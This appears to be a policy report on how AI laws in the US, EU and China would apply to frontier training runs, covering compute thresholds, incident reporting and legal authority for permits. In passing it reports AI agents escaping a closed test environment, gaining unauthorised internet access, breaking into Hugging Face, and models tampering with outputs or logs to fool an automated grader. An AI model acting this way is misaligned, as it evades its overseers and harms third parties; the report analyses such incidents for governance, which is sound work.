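| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not to develop a model with hacking ability | The model would have been illegal |
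| SB 1047 | Security, a shutdown capability and a protocol before training | Possible earlier stop |
| Executive Order 14110 | A report on the training run and its security | Officials would have known of the model but could not have stopped it |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps nothing for the research model, but duties for GPT-5.6 Sol | A report after the attack |
| China's generative AI rules | Nothing, without a public service | None |
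| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Access for government testers on request | Tests might have revealed the danger or repeated the accident |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, without a planned release | None |
| SB 53 | To follow its own safety framework and summarise risks from internal use | No incident report, according to the state |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus audits in Illinois | Auditors might have found the gap in monitoring |
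| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and regular outside assessments | Possible warning in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports and a shutdown capability, though perhaps not for an unreleased model | Little, since OpenAI could argue that the bill excludes events during testing |

California's SB 53 was the main American safety law in force. On 10 August a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Three of the law's four incident categories require harm such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of the fourth category's conditions but doubted that it showed this greater risk.

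Sixteen days after the hearing, OpenAI reported that its models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool the automated grader. It found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The report strengthens the case that the models acted deceptively, but it doesn't settle whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Even if the law had applied, the report would have been due around 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public. A rule covering escapes that hurt nobody would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorised internet access of late May within 15 days, officials would have heard about it in June, a month before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a rule, because it would require loss of control to be reported even if nobody was injured. But OpenAI would still have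 had to recognise what its team had seen. The company now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web.

The EU AI Act probably applied to part of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report for the research model, but that argument is harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been about 25 July. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but a report at that point could only help officials prepare for the next incident.

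Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right about reporting, but it is less clear that the bill would have prevented anything. It required an assessment before a company used its model but exempted testing, so only the duties due before training could have helped. A shutdown capability would not have made much difference, because OpenAI failed to recognise the danger sooner but began stopping the tests on the day of the decisive alert. A protocol with clear conditions for stopping might have changed the decision of 27 June, although OpenAI would have written those conditions itself.

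**A permit to train** might not have stopped the run either. OpenAI had tested its closed environment, and the agents escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about. An official reading the plan in April would probably have approved it. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have been more useful in May, because it required a developer to halt and report when a model did not develop as predicted. A law could require this without making developers get permission to start.

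The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would have come too late, because officials learned of the attack on about 21 July, when OpenAI was already shutting the model down. To suspend it, they would also have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous losses. The regular outside assessments are more promising, because an inspector could have asked in the spring why OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not its hacking tests.

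Existing law has helped somewhat since the attack. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke its consumer protection law, and a group of states demanded that the company stop the testing that led to the break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But investigators and victims can use the law only if they know whose model was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI told it, a week after the attack ended.

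## Can anyone know before training which models will be covered?

A requirement to notify regulators or get approval before training works only if the developer can tell from its own plans that the law will apply. Compute thresholds meet this condition fairly well, because a company has to decide how much computation to buy before it can start training. The developer can tell much less from those plans about how dangerous the finished model will be.

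### Two ways to estimate the computation

The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods. One works from the model's design:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A company planning to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would therefore estimate 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (25 × 10^12), or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the company would count only those.

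The other method works from the hardware:

computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The same company might book 78,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). At 50% utilisation, the total is again about 3 × 10^26 operations.

The first method estimates the total more reliably, because the company chooses both numbers itself, while utilisation is partly a guess. If the chips averaged only 35% utilisation, the run would take about 129 days instead of 90, but the total would stay the same.

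Parameter count alone would be a poor trigger. Among the small models the Commission examined, one with 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much computation to train as one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used about 11 times as much data.

Officials mostly have to take the company's word for these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check them. Outsiders can make rough estimates, but usually only after release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, often infers a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose computation it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computation they use for each answer.

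### One training run under six sets of rules

Suppose the company settles its plan on 10 December, starts training on 1 March and releases the model the following 1 December. If the company spreads the 3 × 10^26 operations evenly over 90 days, the run passes 10^25 operations on day 3 and 10^26 on day 30.

The calendar assumes all six sets of rules are in force and apply to this company, the Chinese office has listed this kind of model, and the company has signed the EU's code of practice. It also assumes the company already meets the FRONTIER Act's financial tests but has never trained a model this large, and that its engineers start using the model for other work on 1 September.

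| Date | Event | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Company settles its plan | EU AI Act: two weeks to notify |
| 24 December | | EU AI Act: notice due |
| 5 January | | Model Law: application accepted by now, if the review takes the full 55 days |
| 15 January | | 2024 US rule: notice of the planned run |
| 21 January | | EU code: safety framework complete |
| 1 March | Training starts | Model Law: permit in hand. SB 1047: security, shutdown capability and published protocol in place |
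| 3 March | Run passes 10^25 | EU AI Act: duties for systemic-risk models apply |
| 30 March | Run passes 10^26 | Nothing new, unless FRONTIER Act status starts only now |
| 15 April | | 2024 US rule: next quarterly notice |
| 29 May | Training ends | |
| 30 May | | FRONTIER Act: framework published, company registered, auditor hired |
| 1 September | Engineers start using the model | SB 1047: assessment and safeguards complete |
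| 1 October | | SB 1047: statement of compliance. China's filing rules: application submitted, at Beijing's average speed |
| 1 December | Release | EU code: model report already sent. FRONTIER Act: report published. China's filing rules: filing complete. Model Law: permit to offer the model |

The Model Law would require the company to act even earlier than the table shows, because the company would also need the permit to design algorithms and label data. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this run would cost about $337 million, so the company would also know well before March that the run would exceed SB 1047's cost threshold.

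The FRONTIER Act's deadline of 30 May would move to 28 June if the company gained its status only when the run passed 10^26.

The calendar also suggests that a threshold's level can matter as much as its wording. A law that applied only after a model passed 10^25 would leave the first three days of this run uncovered, compared with a third of the run if the threshold were 10^26.

### Models that pass a threshold later

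This company knew early that its model would pass the American threshold because it planned to use three times that much compute. Suppose instead that it had planned 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and no further training. In August, encouraged by the results, it added 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It could not have known in March that the model would pass 10^26.

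The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes along with the original run, so the company would become a frontier developer during the second stage. The rule proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 might have missed this model, because neither stage alone exceeded 10^26. SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning would not have covered it, since that rule applied only to models already covered. The EU would have expected notice before the first stage, but only because its threshold is lower.

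Changes by other companies are even harder to foresee. Under the one-third rule in the EU guidelines, someone modifying the 3 × 10^26 model would become a provider after using more than 10^26 operations. But if the modifier doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, which is 30 times lower. An original developer that keeps its figure secret could therefore bring customers who modify its model under the Act. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach these levels yet.

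### How well computation predicts capability

The best evidence here on whether computation predicts capability comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training computation, release date and developer, and how much these three factors left unexplained.

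Computation explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among models from major developers. Ten times more computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, if nothing else changed.

Some models performed far better than others for the same amount of computation, even after allowing for developer and release date. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much computation. So an unusually efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26, although the EU's threshold would barely cover the efficient model and the American threshold would not cover it.

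Computation predicts performance much better among frontier models. Mertens and his colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to it. They illustrate this figure by comparing the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. That comparison covers only two models, but the finding fits the purpose of a high threshold, which is to catch the largest training runs rather than to rank every model.

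The study's data end in March 2025. It calculates computation from parameters and tokens, so it leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A good MMLU-Pro score also doesn't show that a model can break into a network.

### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Algorithms improve quickly enough to make any fixed computation threshold less effective over time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that reaching a given score took 7.5 times as much computation in early 2023 as in late 2024, because of advances that spread across the industry. On a mathematics test, the gain was 11-fold. A 7.5-fold gain means the computation needed halved about every seven months. At that pace, a performance level that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 in a little under two years.

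The gains were larger for small models. Among major developers, the least computation used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold during the study. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. A score that low is not dangerous in itself, but the decline shows how quickly an ability can spread from the largest models to ones that use far less computation.

Later training also weakens the measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that teaching a model to reason at length can greatly improve its performance with little extra data and computation. A company might therefore gain much more capability than one would expect from the added FLOP. Distillation has a similar effect, because a small model can inherit much of a large model's ability, and the EU does not count the large model's training toward the small model's total.

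*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple hypothesis that doubling the computation used in training and halving the computation used on each answer, or the reverse, leaves performance unchanged. If so, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 by using twice as much computation on each answer. This trade-off is unlikely to hold without limit, but it applies at the point where a developer might want to stay below a threshold.

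Ansari lists this as one of four ways to build a frontier model without passing a training threshold, a list he takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. The others are to fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand an already trained model. He also cites a stronger criticism by the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is not stable. The results from the 809 models support her argument more for ordinary models than for the largest ones.

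*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including computation at the time of use in any measure of performance. That would improve the measure but make it useless as a trigger before training, because a developer doesn't yet know how long its customers will let the model work on each problem. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for governing models in use already have a technical basis in commercial products, but all of them need a running model, so they can't be applied before training.

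### How many models will pass

Very few models had passed 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted its threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported passing it, and a handful that outsiders believed had passed it. A later Epoch AI list, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models as above the threshold and 22 more that Epoch AI could not rule out.

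For the 10^26 FLOP threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected growth in spending, chip performance and the number of models released, then sampled from the historical spread of model sizes. The first model Epoch AI knew of above this threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
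| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These counts include only publicly known, notable models. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions once, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models. One company often develops several models, so the number of companies covered would be smaller than the number of models.

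Growth on this scale creates pressure to raise the thresholds. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens more models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

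If a law is meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, its threshold should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train that ability. If it is meant to cover models with abilities no earlier model had, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. Most of these laws use one threshold for both aims. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise the threshold, which suits the second aim better.

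A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest existing training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI's median forecast is that only 11 notable models would meet it in 2030. But companies don't know how much compute their rivals use, so a regulator would have to publish a figure in advance, perhaps once a year.

### Knowing the coverage without knowing the danger

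A developer can usually know before training whether its model will be covered, as supporters of compute thresholds argue. The exceptions are runs planned close to the threshold and models whose total compute grows through later training. In those cases, a duty to track compute and report changes of plan, as in the EU, solves most of the problem.

Knowing how much computation a model's training will use isn't enough to know how dangerous the model will be. Computation predicts general test scores fairly well for the largest models and less well for others, but it gives little information about a particular skill or how the model will behave. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold would probably have treated the two alike.

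This matters little for a notice or a security requirement, but a good deal for a permit.

### Other possible triggers

| Trigger | Where it appears | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | SB 1047 | Yes, from current cloud prices |
| Company's past spending on AI | FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Company's revenue | SB 53, FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Kind of system | Chinese Model Law | Yes for narrow systems, often not for general-purpose ones |
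| Number of users | EU designation | No |
| Forecast capability | Center for AI Policy's draft | Only as a forecast |
| Tested capability | June 2026 executive order | No |

In practice, the cost of a training run closely tracks the computation it uses, but a fixed sum buys more computation each year as chips improve. A fixed cost threshold therefore keeps small companies outside the law more reliably than a fixed number of operations, but it also exempts larger and larger runs.

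Spending and revenue are the easiest to know before training because neither depends on what the next model will be like. The FRONTIER Act looks back 36 months from the first day of each month, so a company could mostly determine its status from its accounts. But a new company that had just raised $5 billion might not reach the act's $1 billion spending threshold until its first large training run was well under way.

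A model's capabilities can't be tested before it is trained, but a law could partly get around this by using tests of the company's previous model. If that model was already good at breaking into computers, the company should expect the next one to be at least as good, and the law could require stronger security before training starts. This rule would use a measurement instead of a forecast, but it would miss companies with no previous model and abilities that first appear in the new one.

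The exemption in the April 2024 version of SB 1047 relied on a similar comparison with an existing model. That comparison is easy for a model meant only to catch up with others, but a model meant to beat every existing one has no suitable counterpart.

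## Do governments have the legal power to condition or stop training?

A government also needs the legal power to act on the training runs it can identify. No American court is known to have ruled on a requirement that AI developers must meet before training, so lawyers there argue by analogy from cases about encryption software, power plants and drivers' licences. In Europe and China, the main question is which institution has the power to make such a rule.

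### The Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirement on a survey power in the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the President require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department relied on this power in its Federal Register proposal for quarterly reports.

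Critics saw little connection between the duty and defence production. At a 2024 U.S. House hearing, one member called it "quite frankly, illegal", said the country was not at war, and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, testified that many of the order's other instructions were lawful but that this one misused the Act.

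The objection about war is weak, because the Act covers peacetime preparation and counts homeland security as national defence. The objection about the lack of a connection is better, at least for some of the questions. Asking which companies plan to build models that the military might buy is an ordinary industry study. Asking whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon is less ordinary, although the department argued that the defence industry had to prepare for such attacks. The survey power probably covered notice of a planned training run, but it is less certain that it covered the results of safety tests.

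Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of approval rules for AI, that nobody challenged the reporting duty before Trump revoked it, but they still consider the Act too risky a basis for regulation. They add that even if the Act lets officials require reports on large training runs, that power would not let them restrict a model's release.

Title I of the Act is more forceful, letting the President prioritise government orders and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Mark and Scher think a broad reading might let him make cloud companies refuse customers the government has not vetted, which could stop some training runs. But the power exists to secure supplies, and using it to keep chips from a developer would serve nearly the opposite purpose. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to Rozenshtein's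 *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in August that most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 and that a House bill would extend them for five years. A reporting duty based on the Act lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing those powers, so a separate statute would be safer.

### Whether an agency could create a permit

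Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the industry from coal to other sources of energy. Rozenshtein notes that the Court has since used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

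A permit requirement for training frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and they find no agency with authority to restrict frontier models in general. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) had already concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) expects that even a Supreme Court aligned with Trump would be reluctant to uphold a permit requirement that no statute plausibly authorizes.

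The doctrine limits agencies and does not stop Congress or a state legislature from requiring a permit by statute, but it affects how Congress should write that statute. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development. But if the new Under Secretary used a general rulemaking power to create a training permit, a court might well block it.

Even with a clear statute, an agency could be slow to issue rules. Mark and Scher calculate that the White House may take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final one, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Getting permission to collect information from companies takes longer, about 268 days in total for the stages they list. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. That would save time, but public commenters also catch mistakes, such as the Commerce Department's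 plan in 2024 to collect training secrets by email.

### Training, speech and prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute objected that the Center for AI Policy's draft permit system would be a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts usually strike down such orders. His objection depends on whether training a model is speech.

Mark and Scher answer separately for each part of a model:

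- **Algorithms** are probably protected, because engineers write them, read them and use them to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, courts in the 1990s sided with a researcher who needed a government licence to publish encryption code.
- **Weights** are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses them number by number.
- **Outputs** are probably protected as the speech of the people who use the model, but not as the speech of the model itself.

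On this analysis, requiring a permit to train is easier to defend than banning the publication of research. A developer without a permit could still publish and discuss its algorithm, and would lose only the right to run it at large scale. Developers have a better argument that their choices during training, such as what a model should refuse to do, are protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether it covers training.

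If a court did treat the permit as a restraint on speech, Mark and Scher would expect it to require clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a government that bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The Center for AI Policy's draft does well on two of these, since officials must decide within 60 days and the developer can go to court. It does badly on standards, because it sets no passing mark. The burden of proof is a problem for permits generally, because most approval systems make the company prove that its product is safe.

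A court would be more lenient towards a rule that applies regardless of the content of a model's output, such as a compute threshold or a requirement to protect the weights from theft. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of speech, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

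A ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979, a judge stopped a magazine from printing what was said to be the design of a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the government better evidence about AI than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but still nothing close to what the Pentagon Papers standard requires.

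Disclosure duties raise a different speech problem, and developers have begun to sue over it. xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of training data, as forced speech and a taking of its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March, although he saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, 2026, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*). The case has gone to a federal appeals court, where the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for applying a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

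In a second case, a court in Minnesota denied xAI an injunction against a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the court did so mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ruling settles little about speech. A confidential notice of a training run should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because the company would not have to tell the public anything.

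### What a developer is owed, and when

The government must also follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A developer would first have to show that it had a protected property interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university owed no hearing to a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended, because he had only hoped for a renewal. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet. But they warn that money already spent on design might create one, so a statute should specify when that interest begins.

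The developer's claim is therefore weakest before training and grows once training begins. If officials refused a permit in February, they might have to follow only the procedure in the statute. If they granted it and then wanted to cancel it in April, halfway through a $300 million run, they would normally have to hold a hearing first. The Supreme Court required one in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) before Georgia could suspend a driver's licence.

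Courts allow the government to act without a prior hearing in emergencies, and more than a century ago the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food on that basis. On similar reasoning, the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model before hearing from the company. The government might still owe the company compensation for its investment, a question Mark and Scher leave open.

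### Export controls on a finished model

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials often send such letters about chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

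The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export at all. The rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the code, and in 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to technology was not a release. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. However, the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

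*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's authority plausible because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The paper also notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

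Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic itself had chosen not to sue. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Even a valid order of this kind would not forbid a domestic release, since a company with reliable identity checks could keep serving its American customers. Export law could hamper training more directly, because foreign researchers might need a licence to work with model weights, the clearest example of controlled technology, but a developer with enough American staff could continue training.

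Courts may also examine whether a national security claim is justified. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism rather than because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That case involved a different government power, but a developer could make the same argument if officials refused it a permit for political reasons.

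### The European Union's internal market power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. A product most obviously affects that market when a company sells it across a border. EU product laws therefore usually impose duties when a company places a product on the market, and let compliant products circulate freely.

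Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising for that reason. A law based on the article has to remove real or likely obstacles to trade, or appreciable distortions of competition.

This does not rule out duties before training. A 2010 directive based on Article 114 requires researchers to get a project authorised before they experiment on live animals. EU rules on clinical trials, which rest partly on the same article, require approval before a trial begins. If France required a permit to train large models and Ireland did not, the EU could probably harmonise those rules too. It would have to show that requiring a permit was proportionate and respected the freedoms of research and business in its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

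The Commission could not require a permit for training on its own authority. Its delegated acts can change details of the EU AI Act, such as the compute threshold, but cannot add an essential new duty. Its early power with the firmest legal basis is to receive notice from developers, which Article 52 expressly provides for. The Act's research exclusion makes it doubtful that the Commission could take stronger action during training.

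Lawmakers could also use access to the European market to regulate training abroad. EU law already generally bars the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, wherever the testing took place.

### China's Administrative Licensing Law

China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, limits who can create a permit. The national legislature can create one by law. Where no law exists, the State Council can create one by regulation or, when necessary, by decision. Local legislatures have a narrower power, and provincial governments can create temporary permits that last up to a year. Central government departments can only add detail to permits that a higher authority has created.

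The internet regulator and six other departments issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, and under the Licensing Law they could not create a permit. This helps explain why the Measures provide for filing and leave permits to other laws and regulations. The scholars wrote their Model Law for the national legislature, which could create a permit. But the Licensing Law only partly explains why the Measures created none, because the State Council could have created an AI permit by regulation. The leadership's wish to encourage AI in 2023 probably mattered too.

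A filing that works like approval fits badly with these rules. In January 2022 the State Council's General Office told departments to treat a requirement as a disguised permit if people had to get approval before starting an activity, even if officials called it a filing. The process for launching a public chatbot looks much like that. The name matters to applicants because the Licensing Law requires written reasons for refusing a permit and lets the applicant seek review or sue. A developer would still have little chance of overturning the system, since Chinese courts cannot annul a department's rules.

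A permit to train could probably meet the law's other conditions. The law allows permits for activities that directly affect national or public security, but discourages them where competition, industry self-regulation or later supervision would be enough.

### Which duties have the firmest legal basis

| Duty before training | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Strong with a statute, arguable under the Defense Production Act | Strong for models meant for the market, under Article 52 | A department can require it if a higher law supports it |
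| Safeguards | Strong with a statute for security, weaker for rules on what a model may say | Doubtful during training unless lawmakers amend the Act | Strong for network and data security, which existing laws already require |
| Permit | Needs a statute with clear standards and access to a court | Needs new legislation | Needs a law, or a State Council regulation or decision |

In the United States and the EU, notice requirements have the firmest legal basis. In China, the firmest basis is for safeguard requirements, because the cybersecurity and data laws already apply while a company is training a model. Permit requirements have the weakest basis in all three systems, but China could change that fastest, since the State Council can create a permit requirement without a vote in the legislature.
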